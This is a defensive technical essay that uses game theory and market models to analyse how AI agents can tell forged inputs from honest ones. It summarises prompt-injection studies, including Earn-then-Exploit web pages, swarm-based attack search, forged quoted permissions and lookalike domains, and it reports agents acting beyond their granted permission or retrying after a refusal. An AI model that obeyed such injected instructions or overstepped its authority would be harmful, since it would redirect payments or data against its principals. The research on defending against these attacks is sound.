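The rule for acting, checking or refusing takes the hostile share, q, as given. But forgers consider the agent's likely response when they choose how many emails to send, how much to ask for and how long to behave well first. A discount that suited last year's mail may be wrong once forgers learn about it.

### Hiding among ordinary orders

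In Glosten and Milgrom's model, each informed customer trades one unit and leaves, so nobody has a reason to hide. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) instead gives all the private information to a single insider, who knows that a large order will move the price against him. Noise traders, Kyle's name for liquidity traders, buy and sell random amounts. Market makers, who take the dealer's role, see only the total of all orders and set the price at the asset's expected value given that total.

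In the version with one round of trading, the asset's value v has a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. The noise traders' total order u has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The insider knows v but must choose his order x before he sees u. Kyle proved that there is exactly one equilibrium in which both sides follow linear rules:

x = (σᵤ/σᵥ)(v − p₀)

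p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ)

The price impact, λ, is how far each extra share ordered moves the price. Given λ, an insider who orders x shares expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is greatest when x is (v − p₀)/(2λ). If he orders that many, the λ above is the one that makes the price equal to the asset's expected value.

Suppose a share is worth $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Each share ordered then moves the price by half a cent. An insider who learns that the share is worth $60 buys 1,000 shares, which raises the expected price to $55 and earns him $5,000 on average. If he bought 500, he would get a better price but earn only $3,750. If he bought 2,000, the price would rise to $60 and he would earn nothing.

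Trading reveals half of the insider's information, meaning the variance of the market makers' estimate falls by half. In the example, the standard deviation falls from $10 to about $7.07. The insider's orders vary as much as the noise traders' do, so half of the variation in total orders comes from private information.

If noise trading doubles, the insider buys 2,000 shares instead of 1,000. The expected price is still $55, market makers learn no more than before, and he earns $10,000. With many rounds of trading, he spreads his orders out, so the price reflects his information gradually. As the rounds approach continuous trading, the final price reflects everything he knows, but he still profits throughout.

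By analogy, more forgeries can go unnoticed when there is more honest mail. A company that receives twice as many honest emails about bank changes can also receive twice as many forged ones without any rise in q. Kyle's market makers also set prices using the whole history of orders. Similarly, an agent should limit the total that a source, or a type of request, can obtain over time.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

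Kyle's insider hides among other people's orders, but an attacker can also create his own cover by being honest for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information or useful services. This can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract, because a good record is worth keeping. In some situations, though, people gain more by exploiting the trust they have built than by preserving it.

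A good record should reassure an agent less the more likely a hostile source is to build the same one. Suppose 5% of sources are hostile and honest sources always help. If hostile sources help half the time, five helpful steps in a row reduce q, the probability that the source is hostile, to 0.16%. If they help nine times in ten, q falls only to 3%. If they always help until they attack, q stays at 5% however long the record is.

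Hostile sources are harder to identify when honest sources also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information. A false statement no longer exposes a manipulator, because an honest adviser could have made the same error, so manipulators can move prices repeatedly without anyone being sure of their motives. Suppose honest sources are right 90% of the time and manipulators 80%. Two wrong statements in a source's first ten raise q only from 5% to about 7.6%.

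The later paper *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) models senders such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, a sender with a very high reputation always lies when the truth doesn't suit it, and the public still follows its advice. Following the advice remains the public's best choice on average because the public is almost sure that the sender is the trustworthy kind.

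An adversary can also build false confidence by doing nothing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) modelled a spy who may have a secret source of intelligence and leaves it unused for a while so that the target thinks it is safe and acts more openly. A year without forged invoices may mean that forgers are absent or that they are waiting for a larger payment.

Starting with small stakes is a natural precaution. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, partners who are unsure of each other jointly choose how much to risk. They generally begin with little and increase it over time, and untrustworthy partners soon reveal themselves. But this result depends on the partners' incentives. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a series of decisions by someone who relies on an adviser and may secretly want different outcomes than the adviser does. When the possible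 conflict is large, the stakes have to grow so that a biased decision-maker has more to lose later than to gain now. Each decision carries 4b² times the stakes of the one before, where b measures the conflict on a scale on which the right answer is either 0 or 1. If b is 1 and there are five decisions, the first carries 0.3% of the total stakes and the last carries 75%. No decisions follow the last one, so a biased decision-maker who has behaved well until then can act on its own preferences with three quarters of the total at stake.

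### A website that helps before it attacks

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tested this strategy on coding agents, which write and run code and can also operate business software. In their Earn-then-Exploit attack, an agent searching for help with a task finds a website the attacker controls. The first five pages give genuine help, and the agent can verify each step, for instance by checking that a tool has installed correctly. The sixth page presents a harmful action as the next required step.

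The researchers built 56 simulated workplaces, one for each combination of eight kinds of work and seven kinds of harm, including leaked data, deleted records and disabled protections. In one, the agent works in accounts payable and the harmful step is changing a payee's account. The attacker controls only a public website, but needs to know the company's workflow and what the agent will search for. The harmful action is always a real feature of the software. The site describes this optional action as necessary and cites deadlines and policies that the agent cannot check.

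A server recorded whether the harmful change took place. Each agent went through each workplace up to twice, and the attack counted as successful if it worked either time.

| Agent | Model | Earn-then-Exploit | Best one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 85.7% | 23.2% |
| ZCode | GLM-5.3-Flash | 67.9% | 25.0% |
| QwenCode | Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.7% | 48.2% |
| Average | | 71.4% | 32.1% |

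No agent took the harmful action when the site gave only genuine help. Because each workplace allowed two tries, the average success rate per try could be anywhere from about 36% to 71%.

The one-step attacks in the table came without any helpful pages, so the comparison mixes the effect of the help with the effect of the final page's wording. A second experiment separated them by adding the same help to two of the older methods, EIA and EVA:

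| Attack | Codex, no help | Codex, five steps | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn-then-Exploit | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Prior help made every attack more effective. Without it, the new attack did hardly better than EIA on Codex.

Help alone was not enough, however. Xu and colleagues also removed one persuasive element at a time from the attack, such as the deadline or the official-looking branding. Even after five helpful steps, these weakened attacks succeeded on Codex only 12.5% to 29% of the time, about as often as the complete attack did with no help. The largest drop came from removing the claim that a policy required the action. On ZCode, the attack depended less on any single element and still succeeded 41% to 54% of the time.

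The researchers call the agents' behavior trust-like and do not claim to know what happens inside the models. Momentum could also explain it, because after five steps of a procedure an agent may treat the sixth as a continuation, whoever wrote it. An attacker benefits under either explanation. A test in which one site gives the help and another makes the request could distinguish the two, but in these experiments the same site did both.

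The agents also did not seem much more careful about actions they could not undo. Of 24 attempts each, 18 irreversible deletions and 14 attempts to weaken a protection succeeded. These breakdowns are less reliable than the overall results, because the paper's totals count all 24 attempts to send a false statement to outsiders as successes, while according to its text ZCode resisted nearly all of them.

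Xu and colleagues tested whether an agent would find such a site by putting the helpful pages, without the attack, on the public web. ZCode found the intended site through an ordinary search engine in 46 of the 56 tasks and followed its guidance in 43. A neutral hint in the instructions about what to search for may have made the site easier to find. Still, the result supports the earlier point that q for a search result can be far above the average for the web.

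### Separating help from permission

Xu and colleagues propose a defense they call action-authorization separation, in which the agent runs three checks before a sensitive action. In the source check, the agent confirms that the action comes from the user or a system rule, or has the user's explicit approval. In the necessity check, it determines whether the task requires the action or a safer route exists. In the authorization check, it uses the company's permission table to determine whether whoever originated the action may order it, and permission is denied by default. If any check fails, the agent takes the safer route or reports that it is stuck.

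The researchers compared this with four existing ideas, which they adapted into written instructions for the agents:

| Defense | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Rank web text below company instructions | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Match identifiers against a trusted registry | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
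| Label web content as untrusted (after CaMeL) | 14.3% | 0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Separate instructions from facts (after StruQ) | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| Check source, necessity and authorization | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The registry result shows why a genuine identifier is not enough, since a supplier's number can be in the registry without the supplier having the right to order the action. The CaMeL row is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, because CaMeL enforces its restrictions in software outside the model, whereas here the model only had instructions to behave similarly.

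The perfect completion rate depended heavily on how the researchers designed the workplaces. Every task had a slower, safe route that avoided the harmful action, so an agent that refused the action could always finish. But in the case of the invoice email, if the supplier really has closed its old account, the agent can't pay it without changing the payment details. Because the request to change them comes from an outsider, it would fail the source check, and the agent would have to stop and ask someone. That may be the right result, but it takes as much staff time as any other check. No workplace contained an honest outsider with a necessary request, so the experiment could not measure how often the defense would delay legitimate work.

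The researchers also ran the original attack, with at most two tries per workplace, rather than redesigning it to beat the defense. The defense is a set of instructions in the system prompt, which leaves the model to judge where an action came from and whether a safe route exists. An attacker who knew this could try to mislead the model about both. Software that looked up the permission table itself would be harder to mislead, provided it received accurate information about who had ordered the action.

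### How the agent's policy changes the hostile share

Suppose a forged invoice email costs the forger $5 to prepare and send, and pays $10,000 if it works. The forger makes money on average if more than 1 in 2,000 attempts succeed.

Suppose a company has received no forgeries for a year and stops making $3 phone calls to check changes of bank details. Every forgery would then succeed, with an expected gain to the forger of $9,995. More forgeries would arrive until q passed 0.03%, the point at which a call is worth making again. If the company went back to calling about every email, and the calls caught every forgery, forgers would give up. The calls would then seem wasteful, and the company would be tempted to stop again.

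Game theorists call this an inspection game. Neither "always call" nor "never call" is stable if each side responds to the other, but a mixture can be. The forger is indifferent between attacking and staying away when

share of emails paid without a call = cost of an attack / forger's gain = 5/10,000 = 1 in 2,000

and the company is indifferent between calling and not calling when q equals c/L, the 0.03% threshold from the earlier rule.

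The hostile share, q, thus depends on the company's costs, and how often the company can skip the call depends on the forger's costs. Cheaper phone calls would mean fewer forgeries. If attacks became cheaper, q would stay the same, but the company would have to call more often.

At this equilibrium, an emailed change of bank details is worth about $16.99 to the company on average. If the company could commit to calling every time, forgers would stay away and each email would be worth $17. So the company gains nothing by being lenient when attacks are cheap. Even if it could commit to skipping the largest share of calls that still deters forgers, it would save only about 0.15 cents per email. If each attack cost the forger $2,000, the company could skip one call in five and save 60 cents per email. A high attack cost makes it safe to skip some calls, but a low count of past forgeries may not,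 because it may only reflect the calls the company used to make.

If 1% of forgeries pass the phone call, a forger still expects to gain $95 per attempt from a company that calls every time. Calling then doesn't deter forgers, and forgeries increase until q reaches about 14%, where refusing is as good as checking. In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of these emails and refuses the rest, and on average it gains nothing from receiving them, as in the dealer's closed market. To avoid this, the company needs a check that passes fewer than 1 in 2,000 forgeries, or a way to make each attempt cost the forger more than $100.

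These calculations assume an unlimited supply of forgers who know the policy and care only about money. Real forgers often send the same message to many companies, as in the campaign Microsoft described, so they respond to how those companies behave on average. One lenient company among many strict ones might go unnoticed until a payment succeeded and the forger came back. Forgers may also keep only part of what a company loses. If the forger kept $2,000 of the $10,000, the success rate at which attacks become profitable would rise to 1 in 400. These factors slow forgers' response to a lenient policy and may limit it, but forgers still have a reason to prefer lenient companies.

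Xu and colleagues' defense had a perfect score, but the test was too small to show that it meets the same threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the attacks' success rate is below 1 in 2,000, a tester would need about 6,000 independent attempts without a success, far more than 56 workplaces can provide.

### Cheaper attacks

Finding an attack that works against a well-trained model used to take a skilled person many hours. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind handed the search to sixteen LLM agents in eight teams. The agents proposed attacks, saw how the target responded, shared notes and built on one another's best attempts.

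The researchers tested the system on 100 scenarios, with a limit of 320 attempts each. In each scenario, the attacker tried to trigger a specific, usually harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record health measurements. Because the action is usually harmless, the agent cannot resist the attack merely by recognising danger, and has to ignore instructions from someone who has no right to give them.

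The table shows the share of scenarios in which the search found a working attack when its agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

| Target model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |

Fewer than 1% of the attacks transferred from Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models, but this resistance to known human attacks did not protect the models from a new search. The attacker's ability also mattered. Searches run on weaker Gemini models found almost no successful attacks against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts.

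The agents broke 65% of the scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts when they started with no list of strategies and kept no record between scenarios. That rose to 95% when they could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios.

A stranger emailing a company would usually have a harder time than the search did. The search received a score for partial success and could see what the target did, and the Gemini models ran without the safeguards Google adds around them. But an attacker can test attacks on his own copy of an agent built on the same model, where he sees everything, and send the company only one that worked.

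Kurakin and colleagues count attempts but don't price them, so the effect on the $5 attack is uncertain. The direction is easier to predict because the attacker pays for a search only once. If the search costs $1,000 and the result works on 1,000 companies with similar agents, it adds $1 to the cost of attacking each one. An attack that costs $1 and pays $10,000 is profitable if more than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed. A company that skips calls because attacks are expensive should reconsider whenever better attack tools appear, even if it sees no change in its own records.

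### What a good record can support

A good record is convincing to the extent that faking it would cost more than it could earn. Suppose a scammer spends $50 on five helpful pages, and the request that follows succeeds seven times in ten. The scheme is profitable if each success earns more than about $71. The record might then justify trusting the site about which version of a tool to install, if a wrong answer would earn the scammer little, but it wouldn't justify letting the site direct a $10,000 payment. If the same pages can fool many agents, the cost per victim is smaller and the record justifies even less trust.

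A supplier with $50,000 of yearly business to lose would be foolish to cheat its customer out of $10,000. Sobel's theory supports this kind of long-term arrangement. But someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can exploit the supplier's reputation and loses nothing when it is ruined. So the supplier's record, though good evidence about the supplier, is much weaker evidence about whoever wrote the latest email.

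The agent should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of claims. Fifty accurate delivery dates are a reason to believe the next one, since a false date would usually earn a forger little and the company would soon notice it. But they are almost no evidence that a new bank account is genuine, because a forger would leave fifty true dates unchanged to redirect one payment. Only the company can give the sender authority to change the account, however accurate the sender's record is.

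## When can only an outside check separate honest input from forged input?

Suppose a supplier changes banks and emails the new account details. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox could have sent the same words from the same address on the same day. An agent cannot tell which happened, however carefully it reads the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian formalize this as a theorem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* and test how readily agents accept forged permission.

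### The theorem

Take an action, such as replying to an email, and two situations. In the honest one the action is appropriate. In the hostile one an attacker has produced the input and the action is inappropriate. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing in both, counting its memory, the conversation so far and the result of every check it has run. Call that observation o, and let p be the probability that the agent acts when it observes o. The proof takes three lines:

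1. Both situations produce o, so the agent acts with probability p in each.
2. It therefore acts in the hostile situation with probability p, and blocks the action in the honest situation with probability 1 − p.
3. These two error probabilities add up to p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the errors then has a probability of one half or more. An agent that always responds to o in the same way makes one of the two errors every time that error is possible. A more capable model can't lower the sum of the two probabilities, which is 1 for every p.

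The theorem applies only if such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that one exists for every agent. Whether one exists depends on what the attacker can control and what the agent can verify. If a trusted check shows the agent whether the action is appropriate, the two observations differ and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that such pairs will be common, because an attacker can invent endless contexts while each kind of check covers only some of them. That argument is weaker for an agent with few tools, because a company has to cover only the actions its agent can take, and mainly those where a mistake would do serious harm.

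Glosten and Milgrom's dealer works under the same constraint. An informed buyer and a liquidity trader make the same request, so the dealer has to quote both the same ask price, though it can still break even by choosing that price well. The agent chooses p instead. With the G, L and q of the earlier rule, its average gain is

p × [(1 − q)G − qL]

This is linear in p, so the agent does best by always acting or always refusing, depending on q. Choosing at random doesn't help when the hostile share is fixed, although it can when forgers respond to the policy.

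The theorem does not involve q. Even when an email could be either honest or an identical forgery, perhaps only one such email in a million is forged. The agent should then act on all of them unless the possible loss is enormous. Some errors are unavoidable, but they don't necessarily cause much loss, so the paper's title is more pessimistic than its theorem.

Real forgeries usually differ from honest emails in some detail. A standard result in statistics says that the rate of blocking honest inputs and the rate of accepting forged ones add up to at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between honest and forged inputs. This distance is the largest gap, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that an honest input falls in the set and the probability that a forged one does. Suppose 40% of honest emails contain a detail that no forger could supply, and the other 60%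 look exactly like forgeries. Then d is 0.4, and an agent that blocks every forgery must also block 60% of honest emails. An outside check helps by increasing d.

### Forged permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of realistic work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in a single clause. In one, the sender claimed that the user's email assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other the sender only invited a reply. Neither used the typical wording of an injection.

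Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails. Their AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve) were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the false claim than to a randomly chosen email without it. A perfect detector would reach 1, and random guessing would reach 0.5.

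Both detectors look for injection wording, which these emails lacked, so the low scores mostly show that the detectors were built for a different attack. A detector trained to spot claims of permission could probably separate the pairs, because the clauses differ. But it could not tell a true claim from a false one in the same words. The theorem covers that case, which the experiment doesn't test directly.

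The same emails then went to two language models that could send replies. The user had allowed replies in half the cases and had asked only for something like a summary in the other half. SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist injection. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| Model | Summary only, neutral clause | Summary only, false claim | Replies allowed, neutral clause | Replies allowed, claim of permission |
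|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim raised the reply rate by only three or four percentage points. The larger failure was that both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign much more often than the other. One possible reason is that SecAlign's training taught it to ignore certain wording but not whose permission counts. Both models may also have been more likely to reply because their instructions said to send appropriate replies without asking the user first.

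SecAlign's training also made it less likely to report attacks. Neither Llama nor SecAlign sent anything when tested on 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. But when asked to flag suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A warning gives the principal a reason to check, so a model that ignores an attack without reporting it is less useful than one that reports it.

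In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote attack emails to another copy of the same model, which read them as the user's assistant. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three independent series of up to 15 emails and could revise its email using feedback after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, while the original emails succeeded in 0.67% (one scenario). The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

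The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. In one scenario, the attacker first claimed that a colleague had given permission, and the assistant refused and warned the user. When the attacker forged a message in which the user herself gave permission, the assistant offered to reply but waited. A vaguer forgery failed because the assistant decided that an audit record needed the user's own approval. The attacker then forged permission for the exact reply it wanted, and the assistant sent that reply.

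The best emails from these runs also worked on other models without changes. Of these emails, 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all four models. The attacker could also read the assistant's instructions, which a stranger normally could not.

Much of this success came from the assistant having a tool for sending email but none for searching the user's sent mail. With a search tool, it could have looked for the quoted message and found no record of it. A missing message isn't conclusive, since people delete mail, but it is a good reason to ask the user. The search takes almost no effort, and a forger without access to the user's mailbox can't control the result.

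Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also told the attacker to use only arguments, such as the harm a delay would do, and not to invent permission. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes invented permission anyway, so the figure overstates what argument alone can do. When argument alone worked, checking the sender's identity would not have helped, because the sender had not lied about who it was.

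### Genuine senders who ask for too much

A genuine sender may still lack the authority to order an action. Two more experiments in the same paper show how agents fail when everyone is who they appear to be.

In the first, a user lets the agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, such as producing financial reports. The same colleague later asks for something outside that permission, such as approving an expense. Across 300 scenarios, agents carried out fewer of these unpermitted requests after handling one to ten permitted ones. They still carried out more than nine in ten permitted requests, so the history had not simply made them reluctant to act.

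In the second, a colleague forwards an outsider's email and makes two requests. One is a permitted internal task, such as updating a record. The other is a message to the outsider that the user has not approved, such as one accepting a contract term. In half of the runs, the user had said beforehand that messages to outsiders needed approval.

| Model | Outside its permission, no history | Outside its permission, with history | Unapproved message, no stated limit | Unapproved message, limit stated |
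|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

Some of the failures in the first experiment are debatable. If a colleague is allowed to create tasks and change their status, many users would not mind if the agent also marked one as urgent, but the test counts that as an error. Approving an expense on the word of someone who is only allowed to request reports is a clearer mistake.

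Perfect sender authentication would have prevented none of these errors, because the agent needed to know what its principal allowed each person to order. It could learn some of this from past exchanges, though an attacker who takes part in the early ones can shape what it learns. A single sentence from the user worked better. It took a few seconds to write and removed every violation by two of the three models.

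When an email asks to change a supplier's bank details, the agent must establish that the supplier sent it, that the sender is authorized to change the supplier's payment details, and that the new account belongs to the supplier. The available checks cover different parts of this list.

### Signed messages

With DKIM, an email signature system, the sending organisation's mail server adds a cryptographic signature to each message, and the receiving server verifies it with a public key that the organisation publishes. Under the IETF standard *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, the owner of the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message by signing it. The signer need not be the apparent author, so a valid signature from one company can accompany a "From" line that names another.

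DMARC checks whether the owner of the domain in an email's "From" line authorised its use for that message. A message passes only if it has a valid DKIM signature, or passes a similar test called SPF, for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). A pass identifies a domain, not a person, and doesn't show whether the message is honest. DMARC also doesn't address misleading display names or lookalike domains. A forger who registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's can set up DMARC for it and pass every time.

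The security company Darktrace found that 62% of the 17.8 million phishing emails it analysed passed DMARC (*62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks*, Security Magazine, 2024). Some honest emails fail, for instance when a mailing list changes them on the way. If 95% of honest emails pass and forged invoice emails pass as often as Darktrace's sample did, a pass lowers q for a change of bank details from 5% to about 3.3%, and a failure raises it to about 29%. The agent should have someone call to confirm the change in either case.

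Comparing the email's domain with the one in the supplier's file gives the agent stronger evidence, because it exposes lookalike domains. It doesn't catch mail sent from the supplier's real domain by an intruder or by an employee with no authority over payments. To skip the phone call on this evidence alone, the agent would need to know that only about one forgery in 180 comes from a supplier's real domain. Few companies could assume that, because mailbox takeovers are a well-known form of this fraud.

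Mail servers run these tests automatically, using almost no resources per message. An agent should always use the result, but mainly to reject crude forgeries and to decide whose track record applies to a message.

### Credentials and payment mandates

Newer schemes sign the permission itself. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, began work in April 2026 on how agents authenticate users and carry out transactions for them. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the alliance. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, argues that payments need a shared way to record consent and delegation, because otherwise every provider will build an incompatible version.

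AP2 uses verifiable digital credentials, which are signed records that reveal any tampering. One kind, the checkout mandate, records what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and the agent shares it with the merchant. An open mandate states the user's goals and limits before the agent has chosen specific items. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, says that either the user signs each mandate or the agent signs it with a key the user has authorised it to use.

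A mandate lets the merchant check that a real customer authorised this agent to buy, but the agent can't use it to check whether the merchant is honest. Suppose a user signs an open mandate to buy a printer for up to $500, and a fraudulent shop persuades the agent that it has the best offer. The signature is valid and the purchase is within the limit, but the user loses the money. The mandate is still useful because it caps L at $500.

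A similar limit would help the invoice agent. If its mandate covered only accounts already on file, even a convincing forged email could not redirect a payment to a new account. That change would need a fresh signature from the principal, so it could no longer happen without the principal's knowledge. The protection would still depend on how carefully the principal checked the request before signing.

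AP2 does not establish which agent is presenting a mandate. According to Eco, a separate Visa scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, does this by adding a signed identity to an agent's web requests. The signature would let a payment service refuse impostors, but a genuine agent can still pass on a stranger's request, as Grok did to Bankrbot.

A more useful credential for the invoice email would be a statement, signed by the supplier's bank, that the new account belongs to the supplier. The agent could then verify the account without trusting the email, but it still couldn't verify that the supplier is owed the money. Both companies and the bank would have to adopt the scheme first, and it wouldn't help honest suppliers who have no credential. A genuine credential also grants no authority by itself, as the registry defense in the test by Xu and colleagues showed.

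### A second source

An agent can also check a claim against a record the sender does not control, such as a purchase order or the supplier's entry in a company register. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention external records as a way to resolve the ambiguity but do not test them.

A second source matters most when the sums are large. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from an industry group that tracks phishing, found that email fraud attempts seeking wire transfers rose by 88% in that quarter, and the average amount sought rose by 45% to $61,732. Suppose L is $61,732 and the other figures are unchanged, with G at $20, q at 5% and a $3 call that passes 1% of forgeries. The call is then no longer good enough, because paying every invoice that passes it would lose about $15 per email on average.

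Now add a second $3 check, which the agent orders only when the first one passes. Suppose it too passes 1% of forgeries when used alone. Its value depends on how often a forgery that fools the first check also fools the second:

| Share of forgeries passing the first check that also pass the second | Average value per email |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent checks) | $12.80 |
| 20% | $7.00 |
| 50% | −$2.30 |

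The second check is enough only if that share stays below about 43%, so the independence of the sources matters more than their number. An intruder who controls a supplier's mailbox may also be able to edit its online portal or redirect its calls, and three web pages that copied one false report count as one source. The agent should check where each source got its information and whether one attacker could have changed them all. A contract signed last year is useful evidence partly because today's intruder could not have written it.

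### Asking the principal

Asking the principal is the most direct check on authority, because only the principal can say what they have authorised. It is a weaker check on facts. If the principal sees only the agent's summary of a forged email, they cannot tell the honest situation from the hostile one either, so the theorem also applies to their decision. A useful question therefore includes something the forger did not write, such as the account the company has paid for the past six years and the supplier's phone number on file.

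Answering requests takes time, and after many of them people stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe.

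The same article reports a more telling experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, auto mode.

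In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116.

Neither result would be good enough for the invoice email. A check that passes 86% of forgeries, as the testers did, would cost the company about $416 per email, and one that passes 11% would still cost at least $36. Phoning a supplier involves far more than a click, so it may fail much less often. But a company that replaces the call with an "approve" button would probably get a failure rate closer to the testers' 86%.

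Many people let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some incidents involved both problems.

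Asking users less often didn't work as a remedy in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

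The group with rules answered an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for the group asked about everything, but it blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). People in the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already at work. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 when asked. The experiment shows that reducing the number of questions is not enough, but it can't show why people with fewer requests approved more of the wrong ones, because the groups differed in several ways at once.

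How often people reject an agent's request seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they have at least read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult.

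The same study cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit or a need to keep moving. An agent that learns from approvals can easily make this mistake. If it treats each one as evidence that an input was honest, its estimate of q will fall as its principal tires. It should learn only from checks that would have exposed a forgery.

A refusal can also fail to stop an agent. One person interviewed for the study turned down several requests, but the agent then tried another way of doing the same thing. If an agent asks whether it may pay a new account and is refused, it should not try to make the payment by another method.

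### Reserving doubt for unknown senders

Customers in the basic dealer models are anonymous, but many real dealers know who is asking for a quote and can sort clients into tiers with different prices. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best quotes for such a dealer. A dealer can estimate how well informed a tier is from how the price moves after its clients trade, but only if the dealer knows which trades came from that tier.

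Authentication also lets an agent attach a record to a sender, though it does not make the sender honest. Herr and Levine point out that a receiver can judge the reputation of mail that passes DMARC, because that mail reliably belongs to the domain it names. Without authentication, any forger who used a good supplier's name would benefit from that supplier's record.

In one of Barzykin and colleagues' examples, an ordinary client tier and an informed one each account for half of the trading in a widely traded currency pair. When the dealer holds no inventory, it should quote the informed tier a wider spread than it would if nobody were informed, and the ordinary tier a narrower one. In simulations, such quotes protected the dealer's expected profit and reduced its risk compared with quotes that ignored the difference between the tiers.

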